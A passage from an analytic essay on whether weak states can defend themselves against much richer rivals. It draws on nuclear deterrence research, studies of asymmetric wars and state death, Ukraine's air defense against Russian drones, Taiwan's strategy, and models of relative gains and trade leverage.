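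Supporters of the argument also point to states without the bomb. Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program years before the American invasion of 2003. Libya gave up its program in 2003, and in 2011 rebels backed by NATO aircraft overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to send the Soviet warheads on its soil to Russia, which seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

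Iraq, Libya and Ukraine never had a working second-strike force to give up. Iraq and Libya never had a bomb, and Moscow controlled the launch codes for the missiles in Ukraine. Kazakhstan and Belarus also sent their warheads to Russia, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs, but no one has invaded any of these three states. Most states have never had nuclear weapons and are at peace, usually because no strong neighbor wants their land. Still, no enemy has ever conquered a nuclear-armed state. This is suggestive rather than conclusive evidence that nuclear weapons prevent conquest, because only nine states have them today and several are great powers that would be hard to conquer anyway.

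### Getting the weapons

A state that wants nuclear weapons for protection must first survive the attempt to get them. Waltz expected that only governments able to sustain an expensive technical program for many years would succeed. Sanctions add to the economic burden. The UN Security Council, for example, has banned North Korea's exports of coal and textiles and capped its oil imports. A dictatorship with little trade could bear such sanctions, but a country that depends on exports would find it much harder. South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1980s dropped their weapons programs under pressure from the United States, which protected them both.

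The rival may also attack before the first weapon is ready. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Waltz thought the 1981 raid had achieved little, because Iraq could start again in greater secrecy and each further raid would carry more risk. Iraq did try again, but the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its program, and Syria never rebuilt its reactor. Preventive attack seems to work better than Waltz expected when the attacker is much stronger and willing to attack again.

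The threat of artillery attack helped North Korea protect itself while it developed nuclear weapons. A small state without such a threat is exposed to attack for several years while developing them, with neither a strong defense nor a deterrent. Nuclear weapons are therefore easiest to get for a state that already has some other protection.

### Better sensors and more accurate missiles

Lieber and Press (2017) argue that the computer revolution is making nuclear weapons easier to destroy. States protect these weapons mainly by hiding them and by hardening them, which means putting them in reinforced silos or shelters. Greater accuracy has undone much of the benefit of hardening. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 percent chance by 2017.

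Accuracy also lets an attacker send several warheads at one silo. In the past, a warhead that missed threw up a cloud of debris that could destroy those behind it, but few warheads now miss. In Lieber and Press's model, a 1985 strike with two warheads for each of 200 silos leaves 42 intact. A modern strike of the same size destroys all 200 if the attacker can quickly replace missiles that fail during launch.

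Accurate weapons can also be smaller. Lieber and Press simulated nuclear attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea. In their simulation, ten large warheads exploding at ground level killed millions of people across the peninsula, mostly through fallout. Twenty very small bombs exploding higher up were as effective against the sites, and the death toll was closer to that of conventional fighting, provided that the sites were outside cities. A lower death toll might lead a leader to consider a strike they would otherwise never order.

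Hiding weapons still protects them better than hardening does, but Lieber and Press think hiding is becoming more difficult. They modeled a hunt for truck-mounted North Korean missiles. U.S. and allied radar satellites could pass over as often as every 24 minutes. Four drones flying outside the country could watch 54 percent of its roads, and adding four stealthy drones inside it would raise the total to 97 percent.

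An attacker that can see a road may still fail to destroy the missiles that use it. The launcher may be in a tunnel, and an aircraft that finds it on the road has to hit it before it moves. Even if each launcher had a 97 percent chance of being destroyed, a force of twenty would have a 46 percent chance of keeping at least one, assuming independence. Waltz recalls that in 1962 American air commanders promised that a strike would destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee destroying the rest. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school that holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters a good deal.

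Submarines are harder to find than trucks. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. The objection seems fair, but it concerns the submarines of the world's richest state. During parts of the Cold War, the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Soviet leaders learned of the problem in the late 1960s, but their navy needed more than a decade to develop good countermeasures. A small state would have less money to fix such a weakness and might not discover it at all.

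Lieber and Press expect the side hunting for nuclear weapons to keep its advantage because it is usually richer and many countermeasures create new weaknesses. A missile crew that stays off the radio, for example, is harder to find but easier to cut off from its commanders. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their Belfer Center summary of the article, concludes that technology is widening the gap between stronger and weaker nuclear states. If so, nuclear weapons make safety independent of relative power only until a rich rival can afford the means to find them.

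### What AI could change

AI could help a state find an enemy's mobile missiles and submarines by sorting through more satellite images, radar returns and underwater sound than human analysts can. It might detect that certain trucks always leave a base before a missile exercise, or pick out a faint engine noise that analysts had dismissed as background. For a small arsenal, the worst case is a discovery that exposes every launcher at once, because adding warheads of the same kind would then not make the arsenal more likely to survive an attack.

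Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025 that AI was unlikely to end nuclear deterrence soon. An attacker would need to find and destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons at almost the same moment. Even with better software, submarines would be hard to track because seawater weakens and bends sound, and a mobile missile launcher seen ten minutes ago may have moved. A government also cannot rehearse the whole attack against the real enemy, so its leaders would be risking their cities on a system that had never carried out such an attack.

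A state hiding its launchers can use AI too. Edward Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that AI could make deception more effective, for example by helping a state produce false signals that mislead the other side's sensors. These arguments are more reassuring for Russia or China, with hundreds of launchers spread over huge territories, than for a state with twenty launchers and a few hundred miles of road. They also depend on how quickly AI improves, which forecasters have often underestimated.

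An attacker might instead try to stop the launch order by killing the leaders who can give it or hacking the computers and radios that carry it. AI that finds software flaws could make hacking easier, although governments can keep these systems simple and off the internet. A state can also prepare for the loss of its leaders by letting officers launch without an order. North Korea's September 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system. Such arrangements raise r, the chance of retaliation, but also the chance that a false alarm starts a nuclear war. Waltz himself held that a sound deterrent must not depend on firing early in response to what may be a false alarm.

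### What the threat does not cover

A threat of nuclear retaliation is most believable when a state's survival is at risk. Waltz thinks this gives weak states an advantage, because they can lose so much so quickly in a conventional war that a rival will readily believe they might use the bomb. The threat is much less believable over a small piece of disputed land. In 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked land that Israel occupied, even though Israel probably already had nuclear weapons. In 2024 Ukraine, which has none, seized part of Russia's Kursk region and held it for months.

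Minor attacks also bring smaller gains, so a smaller threat should be enough to prevent them. But the chance of retaliation may fall faster than the gain. A rival might put r at 60 percent if its army were approaching the capital, and at practically zero if it took one uninhabited island. It could then take another island the next year. Fried writes that France deliberately leaves the limits of its vital interests vague to make this sort of probing riskier.

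Nuclear weapons can also make limited attacks more tempting for the side that has them. The Atlantic Council's *Deterrence is crumbling in Korea* (2024) rates a full-scale North Korean attack to reunify the peninsula among the least plausible ways for deterrence to fail. It describes limited coercion by the North, followed by escalation on both sides, as far more likely.

As Jervis points out, security under deterrence depends on what each side believes about the other's resolve. Walls and mountains slow an invader even if the defending government is timid, but a nuclear force doesn't protect a country if its rival is convinced that the government would surrender rather than see its cities destroyed in reply.

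Individuals cannot use retaliation as a substitute for defense. A journalist can encrypt her messages to protect them from a government millions of times richer than she is, but she cannot threaten it with unacceptable damage, and the police could arrest her for trying to acquire the means to do so.

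## What wars between unequal states show

Most weak states have no nuclear weapons and cannot defend every mile of their borders, yet some have beaten or outlasted much stronger enemies. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) counts how often this has happened since 1800 and tries to explain it.

### Two centuries of unequal wars

Arreguín-Toft measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, since figures for national income do not go back far enough. He halved the stronger side's score because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. He counted a war as asymmetric if the halved score was still at least five times the weaker side's.

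This threshold is lower than it sounds, because population and armed forces both tend to grow with the size of a country, and multiplying them exaggerates the gap. A country with 3.2 times its enemy's people and 3.2 times its soldiers meets it. The United States had roughly ten times as many people and soldiers as North Vietnam in 1965 and, with its allies, scored 53 to one.

Arreguín-Toft's book *How the Weak Win Wars* covers 200 wars between unequal sides up to 2003. The weaker side won 28.5 percent of them, and its share of victories rose from 12 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 51 percent in the second half of the twentieth. In an earlier article with the same title, he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. That makes sense if the weaker side wants only to survive, but a stalemate can leave the stronger side holding part of the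 weaker side's land.

He explains these victories by strategy. A side with a direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's forces or keep them from taking territory. A side with an indirect strategy tries to break the enemy's will to fight, which weak sides do through guerrilla war and strong ones through blockade, bombing or the systematic killing of civilians. The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides chose the same kind of strategy, while the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which they chose different kinds. Wars between sides with different kinds of strategy lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for the others, and he argues that delay turns the stronger side's public and leaders against the war.

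The share of asymmetric wars in which the two sides used mismatched strategies rose from 6 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22 percent after 1950. Arreguín-Toft thinks this explains why weak sides began to win more often, but it can account for only a small part of the change. If weak sides had always won 63 percent of the mismatched wars and 24 percent of the others, the shift would have raised their share of victories by about six percentage points, whereas the actual increase was 39 points. The spread of modern small arms to poor countries and the growth of nationalism may each explain some of the rest, but these totals are not enough to separate their effects.

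He expects a small state that tries to hold its border, which is a direct defense, to lose quickly to a direct attack by a much stronger state. Guerrillas do better, but they leave their farms and towns in enemy hands while they fight, and they depend on the enemy's restraint. In the Caucasus, Muslim fighters called the Murids resisted the Russian Empire from 1830, using the forests of Chechnya for cover. Russian troops eventually cut down the forests and brought up heavy artillery, and resistance collapsed in 1859.

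### Which states disappear

A state can survive losing a war, and it can also disappear without fighting one. In *State Death in the International System*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2004) studied why states disappear and found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. Location predicted survival better. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. In the safety condition, this fear raises the share of its resources that each rival will devote to conquest, whatever the buffer state does.

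Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), she writes that a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently. After 1945, violent deaths nearly stopped. Fazal attributes this mainly to a norm against taking territory by force, and in *State Death* she gives the United States much of the credit for that norm.

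If she is right, many small states have owed their safety since 1945 more to other countries' restraint than to their own defenses. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, doubts that the norm had this effect. In his data, attempts to seize parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had found. Governments now more often take small places with few people and no garrison, then try to avoid a war over them. Altman concludes that the constraint is on aggression likely to cause a war, rather than on changing borders. On either account, a small state today is more likely to lose a small piece of territory, such as an island, than to be conquered outright.

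The norm against conquest can also weaken. Fazal (2025), in *Conquests Are Back*, points to Azerbaijan's takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, which drew little international response, and expects more governments to test the norm by seizing small areas of territory.

Conquest is not always permanent. About half of the states eliminated by force since 1816 later regained independence, and Fazal identifies nationalist resistance as an important predictor of which ones do. But Poland, whose neighbors finished dividing it in 1795, did not return until 1918.

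### Strength and distance

The economist Kenneth Boulding gave a more physical reason why a weak state may be safe from a strong one. In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), he argued that a country is strongest at home and gets weaker with distance, because it has to move and supply its forces. If the decline is steady, a country with strength H at home has this much left after s miles:

H − c × s

Here c is the strength a state loses per mile. A weaker state can hold its own territory if its strength at home is greater than the rival strength that reaches it. Suppose the rival has a strength of 100, the small state has 5, and the rival loses one unit every ten miles. The small state is stronger on its own ground only if the rival is more than 950 miles away. If both sides double their strength, the required distance rises to 1,900 miles, although the ratio between them is still twenty to one.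 As in Hirshleifer's difference form, growth on both sides hurts the weaker side.

Miles are a rough measure of how well distance protects a weak state, because ships carry heavy loads much more cheaply than trucks. In 1990 and 1991 the United States moved an army more than 7,000 miles to Saudi Arabia, with about 85 percent of its dry cargo going by sea. But the army could unload in Saudi ports, which Iraq did not attack during the buildup. Water therefore protects a weak state best when that state can sink ships on the way or keep them from landing, and distance can protect it much less when the enemy has a base nearby.

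Distance may also explain some of the victories that Arreguín-Toft attributes to strategy. In many of the wars he studied, including the American war in Vietnam and Europe's colonial wars, the stronger side fought far from home.

### Ukraine's resources and Russia's

Ukraine shares more than 1,200 miles of land border with Russia, so distance gives it little protection. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, it had about 3.5 times Ukraine's population and more than four times as many active troops. On Arreguín-Toft's measure of relative power, Russia's advantage was roughly eight to one.

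The economic gap was wider. In 2024 Russia's economy was worth about $2.2 trillion and Ukraine's about $190 billion, which makes P more than 11. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Russia spent $149 billion on its military that year, or 7 percent of its income, while Ukraine spent $65 billion, or 34 percent. Because Ukraine spent a larger share of its income, Russia's lead in military spending was only 2.3 to one, which is consistent with Hirshleifer's paradox of power.

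Ukraine could spend a third of its income on the war partly because foreign governments paid for much of its civilian budget, including pensions and teachers' salaries. They also sent weapons and other military aid, which the institute valued at $35 billion or more for 2023. That aid and Ukraine's own military spending together equaled about 91 percent of Russia's military spending. Dollar comparisons probably understate Russia's effort, because Russian soldiers and shells cost less than Western ones. Even so, the war is a poor test of whether a defender can hold out alone against an enemy that outspends it ten or twenty to one.

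### The price of shooting down a drone

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with large numbers of Geran-2 drones, its version of the Iranian Shahed, a slow propeller aircraft that explodes on impact. Estimates of the price of one Geran-2 in 2025 ranged from about $35,000 to $70,000. A missile for the American Patriot air defense system cost about $4 million, while a Ukrainian interceptor drone, which chases and destroys other drones, cost about $2,500.

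Suppose Russia sends 100 drones at $50,000 each, for a total of $5 million. If Ukraine needs two $2,500 interceptor drones to destroy each Russian drone, stopping them all would cost $500,000, a tenth of what Russia spent. If Ukraine fires a $4 million Patriot missile at each drone, the defense would cost $400 million, 80 times what Russia spent.

This calculation leaves out the radars and crews that interceptor drones need, as well as what each attacking drone would have hit. Firing a $4 million missile to save a $20 million transformer is sensible, but a country with few such missiles then has one fewer against ballistic missiles, which cheap interceptors cannot stop. *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026) reported in November that interceptors and mobile gun crews were catching most slow drones, while Ukraine was asking its allies for help against ballistic missiles.

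Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, describe how Russia adapted to Ukraine's cheap defense against drones. In one week in May 2026, Russia launched 2,500 drones and Ukraine shot them down at a high rate, after which Russian launches fell noticeably. But Russia was preparing jet-powered drones, which are much harder for interceptors to catch. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the change.

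Ukraine quickly got better at shooting down Russia's jet drones. In late September, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reported that it was stopping just over half of them. In October about a third got past the defenses, according to *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026). By early December Ukraine said it was stopping around 80 percent, and *How Ukraine Is Adapting Its Air Defenses to Russia's Jet-Powered Drones* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) partly credited fighter jets, including American-made F-16s. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that by October shooting down one jet drone cost between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon.

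If Ukraine intercepts 55 percent of jet drones, Russia has to launch 2.2 on average to get one through. At 80 percent, it has to launch five. Ukraine therefore more than doubled the price of each successful drone in about ten weeks, but a richer attacker can afford to pay more. Citing internal Russian documents, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said Russia planned to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. That is 8 percent of Russia's military spending in 2024 and nearly a fifth of Ukraine's.

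Even defenses with high success rates can let many drones through. In one week of November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of Russia's jet drones and neutralized 91 percent of the others. According to Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, it failed to stop 255 jet drones and roughly 70 others.

### What else stopped the Russian army

Small attack drones were still scarce in February 2022, so they cannot explain why Ukraine survived the first months of the war. Russia's mistakes explain a good deal. It sent fewer than 200,000 troops along several routes at once, apparently expecting the government to fall within days, and Fazal notes that President Vladimir Putin badly misjudged Ukrainian resistance. Geography also helped Ukraine. Its forces flooded the Irpin River valley near Kyiv, attacked Russian columns that were stuck on a few roads, and had room to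 give up ground in the south and east without losing the capital.

Portable anti-tank missiles from the United States and Britain helped stop those columns, so it is hard to separate the effect of technology from that of foreign aid. Aid also mattered later. When the US Congress held up new funding in the winter of 2023–24, Ukrainian gunners ran short of shells, and in February Ukraine lost the town of Avdiivka. Russia had been attacking the town for months with heavy losses, so the shortage was probably not the only cause.

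The best evidence that technology favored defenders is that both Russia and Ukraine struggled when they attacked. In the summer of 2023, Russian minefields and trenches stopped a Ukrainian offensive equipped with Western tanks. By 2025, drones had made it dangerous to move within about ten miles of the front. Russia's net gain in November 2026 was just under 20 square kilometers (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026, *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*). Ukraine's General Staff estimated that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded that month, about 3,400 per square kilometer gained, though armies often overestimate enemy losses. Drones probably explain much of the defenders' success, together with how Ukrainian troops used them, which Biddle calls force employment.

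A defensive advantage does not always help the poorer side. In 2023 it helped Russia hold land it had already taken from Ukraine. Drones do not always favor the defender either. In 2020 Azerbaijan, whose economy was more than three times the size of Armenia's, used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian tanks and artillery in and around Nagorno-Karabakh, and recovered much of the territory it had lost in the 1990s.

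### What holding off has meant

The front in late 2026 was close to a standstill. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged on November 1 that Russia had lost the initiative across the theater as a whole (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses*, 2026). The institute recorded a small net Russian gain for November, whereas Jomini of the West, in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (2026), counted a sixth straight week of net Russian losses at the end of that month. The two counts differ by a few square miles, and Russia still holds roughly a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea.

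Zelensky said in February 2025 that more than 46,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died, and outside estimates are considerably higher. By the end of 2025 the United Nations had verified about 15,000 civilian deaths. Millions of people have left the country. The World Bank and its partners estimated in February 2025 that rebuilding would cost $524 billion over ten years, nearly three times Ukraine's annual income.

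A stable front does not protect the cities behind it. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* (Bern, 2026) reports that Russia was intensifying its strikes on Kyiv and other cities in early December, with three daytime attacks in a row. Ukraine has avoided conquest, but its defenses neither deterred the invasion nor ended the bombardment.

### Taiwan and the case for many small weapons

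Taiwan is close to the hypothetical small state. China, which claims the island, had an economy more than twenty times as large in 2024. The Stockholm institute put China's military spending at $314 billion, about 19 times Taiwan's $16.5 billion. Taiwan spent only about 2 percent of its income on defense, a far smaller share than Ukraine, although its government plans to reach 5 percent by 2030.

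Taiwan's main protection is a strait about 80 miles wide at its narrowest. An invading army would have to cross it in ships, which are expensive and slow to replace. Analysts often count only about fourteen beaches suitable for a large landing. The strait limits how many of China's soldiers can fight at once, as a mountain pass would.

Admiral Lee Hsi-min, who headed Taiwan's armed forces from 2017 to 2019, argued that Taiwan should exploit this barrier with many small, cheap weapons, such as sea mines, truck-mounted anti-ship missiles, portable anti-aircraft missiles and drones. Chinese missiles could destroy fighter jets on their runways in the first hours of a war, but would have trouble finding hundreds of trucks. The exchange could also favor Taiwan. If an anti-ship missile costs $2 million and one in ten hits, Taiwan spends $20 million to hit a landing ship that may have cost several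 hundred million dollars and carries hundreds of soldiers. (The missile's price and hit rate are invented.)

In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda assess the drone part of this strategy with four indicators taken from Glaser and Kaufmann: cost, territorial goals, how well each side uses its forces, and force employment. They conclude that drones can improve Taiwan's position by increasing Chinese losses, complicating supply and making the outcome harder to predict before a war. But this advantage depends on whether Taiwan can buy drones at a reasonable cost, keep producing them, change how its forces fight, and deal with China's countermeasures. They describe the balance in the strait as changing, because drones make both sides adapt faster. They argue that Taiwan has to keep up technologically as China expands its own drone forces in order to preserve deterrence.

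China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so a contest in producing cheap weapons would favor China over Taiwan. A sea mine near a landing beach helps Taiwan far more than China, but China can use a long-range attack drone as well as Taiwan can.

### Blockade and bombardment

China may be able to get what it wants from Taiwan without landing an army. Taiwan imports about 96 percent of its energy, and in 2025 it stored only about eleven days' supply of natural gas, its largest source of electricity. Chinese ships could turn tankers away, or missiles could hit the ports and gas terminals. Mines and anti-ship missiles near the beaches would do little to stop either.

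Arreguín-Toft's theory gives some reason to think Taiwan could withstand a blockade or bombing. He classes blockades and strategic bombing as indirect attacks, which tend to fail against a direct defense because they take a long time and often stiffen resistance. German bombing did not make Britain surrender in 1940, and years of American bombing did not make North Vietnam change its aims. But both countries could still get supplies, Britain by sea and North Vietnam from China and the Soviet Union, so their examples are less reassuring for an island whose attacker controls its supply routes.

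Ukraine has partly broken a blockade with cheap weapons. It has almost no warships, but its missiles and explosive sea drones drove much of Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea, and in 2023 it reopened a shipping route for grain. The ships could follow the coasts of Romania and Bulgaria, which belong to NATO. If China blockaded Taiwan, ships bound for the island would have no such route, and China's navy is far larger than Russia's.

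Taiwan could hold out longer with more fuel in storage and power stations that are harder to knock out. It would probably still need another country to escort ships or threaten China with a wider war. Even plans to defeat a landing often assume foreign help. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, described a plan to use drones to make the Taiwan Strait impassable for about a month, giving the rest of his forces time to act.

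Small weapons on Taiwan also do little to protect its outlying islands. Kinmen is only a few miles from the Chinese city of Xiamen, and the Pratas Islands, far southwest of Taiwan, have a small garrison and no permanent civilian population. Pratas fits Altman's description of the places governments now try to seize without starting a war.

### Which advantages come from technology

Ukraine and Taiwan have different advantages, and few of them come from weapons.

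| | Ukraine | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural barrier** | Some rivers, but a long land border | A strait at least 80 miles wide |
| **Room to retreat** | Hundreds of miles | Less than 100 miles from coast to coast |
| **Military spending in 2024** | 34 percent of income | About 2 percent of income |
| **Outside supplies** | By land, through NATO countries that Russia has not invaded | By sea and air, within range of Chinese missiles |
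| **Cheap defensive weapons** | Millions of drones a year | A small but growing industry |

Only the last row is mainly about technology, and the value of the weapons in it depends on the other rows. Ukraine could build and buy so many drones because its people accepted a huge military budget and foreign governments paid many of its other bills. Taiwan's anti-ship missiles would be far less useful if China could invade by land. Cheap weapons have made it much more expensive to take ground from Ukraine, but Ukraine survived its most dangerous months before it had many of them. Neither country has yet shown that a weak state can, without outside help, hold off an enemy that outspends it twenty to one.

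## What a weaker side can lose without being conquered

Suppose the small state does make itself too hard to invade, and its rival's government believes an attack would fail. The small state's leaders might then wonder whether they still need to care how rich the rival becomes.

Many realists would say that relative gains matter. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued that insecure states considering cooperation ask who will gain more, rather than whether both will gain. If the gains are split two to one, the side with the larger share may spend the difference on ways to harm its partner.

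The political scientist Joseph Grieco turned this worry into a formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He was answering scholars who thought that international institutions could overcome the main obstacle to cooperation, the fear of being cheated. Grieco replied that states also fear an honest partner who gains more than they do. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as:

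U = V − k × (W − V)

V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between the two. If a trade deal gives the small state $2 billion and its partner $10 billion, U is 2 − 8k. This is negative when k is above 0.25, so the small state turns down the $2 billion. Grieco expected k to be larger between old enemies than between allies, but always above zero.

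### Powell's model

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) omits k, so the states in its model care only about their own total payoff. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) explains the reasoning with Powell's comparison to economics. Economists assume that a firm maximizes profit whether it is a monopolist or has a hundred competitors, and they explain its behavior by the market it is in. Powell wanted to explain states' behavior in the same way, by the constraints they face.

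In the model, two states first choose their economic policies. Both do better if they both open their markets than if neither does, but each does best if it keeps its own barriers while the other opens up. They may then fight, and the state that gained more from these policies is more likely to win, though fighting also causes losses. So before agreeing to a deal, each state has to work out whether the other would later find it worthwhile to attack.

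The usual argument for cooperation is that a state that cheats can expect retaliation later. As the blog post points out, this argument fails if one side can eliminate the other, because the victim may not survive to retaliate.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Powell. The trade deal again gives the small state $2 billion and its rival $10 billion. Conquest would gain the rival $100 billion and cost the small state the same amount. The deal raises the rival's chance of winning a war from 50 to 60 percent, because the rival spends its larger gain on arms.

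| Cost of a war to each side | Rival's expected profit from attacking, without the deal | Rival's expected profit from attacking, with the deal | Small state's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | −$30 billion | −$20 billion | Accept |
| $55 billion | −$5 billion | $5 billion | Refuse |
| $40 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | Refuse |

When war costs $80 billion, the rival will not attack with or without the deal, so the small state can take its $2 billion and ignore the rival's $10 billion. At $55 billion, the deal makes war profitable for the rival. At $40 billion, the rival attacks in any case, and the deal adds $10 billion to the small state's expected losses in return for $2 billion. If the deal instead gave each side $6 billion and left the odds even, the small state could accept it at all three costs.

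Powell reached the same conclusion in general terms. Even if each state cares only about its own payoff, states can sustain cooperation that brings them unequal gains only when fighting would do too much harm for force to be a real option. In a 1994 article he added that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. How much a state worries about relative gains depends on its security environment, including the offense-defense balance, so Grieco's k has to be explained rather than assumed.

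A strong defense can bring k close to zero. If it cuts the rival's chance of winning a war to 2 percent without the deal and 3 percent with it, the rival's larger gain from the deal adds only $1 billion to the expected value of attacking, and any plausible war would cost more than the attacker could expect to win.

### When the gap still matters

Strong defenses remove the worry about a rival's relative gains only while they can still hold that rival off. If a small state's defenses can hold off a rival up to 25 times as rich, and the rival is now 20 times as rich, a deal that makes the rival grow 2 percent a year faster than the small state would bring it to that limit in about eleven years.

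Trade with a much larger economy may well have the opposite effect, however. Suppose a deal adds $1.5 billion to the small state's annual income and $3 billion to its rival's. The rival gains twice as much, but its gain is 0.3 percent of its income, while the small state's is 3 percent. The ratio between them falls from 20 to about 19.5. By Grieco's formula the small state should worry, but by the safety condition it has become slightly safer. (If war follows Hirshleifer's difference form, in which the absolute gap decides the outcome, the worry returns.)

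A state also has less reason to refuse a profitable deal just to hold back a rival when there are many other countries, because it would fall behind those that accept such deals. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains can block cooperation between two states but matter much less among many.

Some evidence suggests that people care about relative gains even when war is out of the question. In 1990 the economist and lawyer Robert Reich asked several American audiences to choose between two futures. In one, the American economy grew by 25 percent in a decade and Japan's by 75 percent. In the other, both grew much less but at nearly the same rate. Most groups, apart from economists, chose slower growth. Japan was an American ally with American troops on its soil, so few of them can have feared a Japanese invasion. The survey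 was informal and may have measured little more than pride. But a richer Japan could have bought American companies, set technical standards and won over other governments without using force.

### What arms buy in peacetime

In Powell's model, arms matter only if there is a war. In Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), arms also influence how two states settle disputed issues, such as fishing rights or the use of a shared river. Each state chooses in every period how much to arm and whether to attack.

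*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* adds the offense-defense balance to Fearon's model. In this model, peace is expensive even if both governments understand each other perfectly. Money spent on arms cannot be spent on anything else, so the status quo becomes less attractive and a war that might end the need for arms becomes more tempting. Each side then has to arm more heavily to deter the other. The paper measures the cost of anarchy as the difference between what states actually get and what they would get from permanent peace with no arms.

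Its equations show how much a defensive advantage can save. Suppose, using invented values, that the disputed issues are worth half of a state's annual income and the other side's land is worth another half to whoever conquers it. A war costs the winner half of its original income every year afterward, and each government values next year at 90 percent of this one. Both states can then keep the peace by spending 1.6 percent of their income on arms if B is 6, 3.8 percent if B is 3, and 7.4 percent if B is 2. If B is 1, no amount of arms spending prevents war. If war cost the winner more than 70 percent of its original income each year instead of half, neither state would attack at any value of B, because even a certain victory would not be worth it.

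These results are for two equal states. An unequal pair would have a further problem. Relative power matters in Fearon's model even during peace, because each side's share of the disputed issues depends on how much it arms, and B does not enter into that part of the model. If the shares were proportional to military spending, a state that spent $30 billion against its rival's $1.5 billion would get 95 percent of whatever was in dispute without fighting. That is probably too pessimistic, because an army that cannot invade should count for less in negotiations, and the model assumes the link between arms and bargaining power rather than deriving it.

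### Survival, freedom from coercion and influence

A weaker side may want three things from its independence: survival (security in the narrow sense), freedom from coercion, and influence. It is free from coercion if nobody can make it change its policies by threatening to hurt it.

A defensive advantage can let a weaker state survive, within the limits set by the safety condition. It can also protect the state from some kinds of coercion, since a rival gains nothing by threatening an invasion that would fail. But it doesn't protect the state from threats that don't involve crossing its border.

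Before 1914, Britain could coerce Germany but could not threaten its survival. Jervis quotes the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, who told the king that no naval victory could bring Britain "any nearer to Berlin". But the British navy could reach German colonies and merchant ships, which Germans regarded as hostages in any quarrel. During the First World War, the British blockade contributed to hunger that killed several hundred thousand German civilians.

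Switzerland faced the same problem in the Second World War, and its situation was closer to the small state's. It had about 4 million people, and after France fell in 1940 Germany and its allies surrounded it. The Swiss army prepared to retreat into the Alps and threatened to blow up the railway tunnels between Germany and Italy. Germany drew up invasion plans but never used them. Historians disagree about how much the army helped prevent an invasion.

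Switzerland's mountains may have saved it from conquest, but it imported nearly all of its coal, and most of that came from Germany, which stopped deliveries in June 1940. In August the Swiss government agreed to lend Germany money to buy Swiss goods, including weapons. By the end of the war Germany owed Switzerland more than a billion francs.

### Trade as leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a country gains power over a trading partner when the partner would find it harder to do without the trade. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's.

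The same deal that narrows the ratio of resources can therefore make the weaker side easier to coerce. If the rival ends the trade, which is worth $1.5 billion to the small state and $3 billion to itself, it loses twice as much money as the small state. But the rival loses only 0.3 percent of its income, while the small state loses 3 percent, so the rival can bear the loss for longer.

A cutoff can eventually affect survival too. If it reduced the small state's income by 10 percent, to $45 billion, the rival would be 22 times as rich instead of 20, and the small state would have a smaller budget to pay for the same defenses. The state may also need imported parts to keep its missiles working.

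### Chokepoints and surveillance

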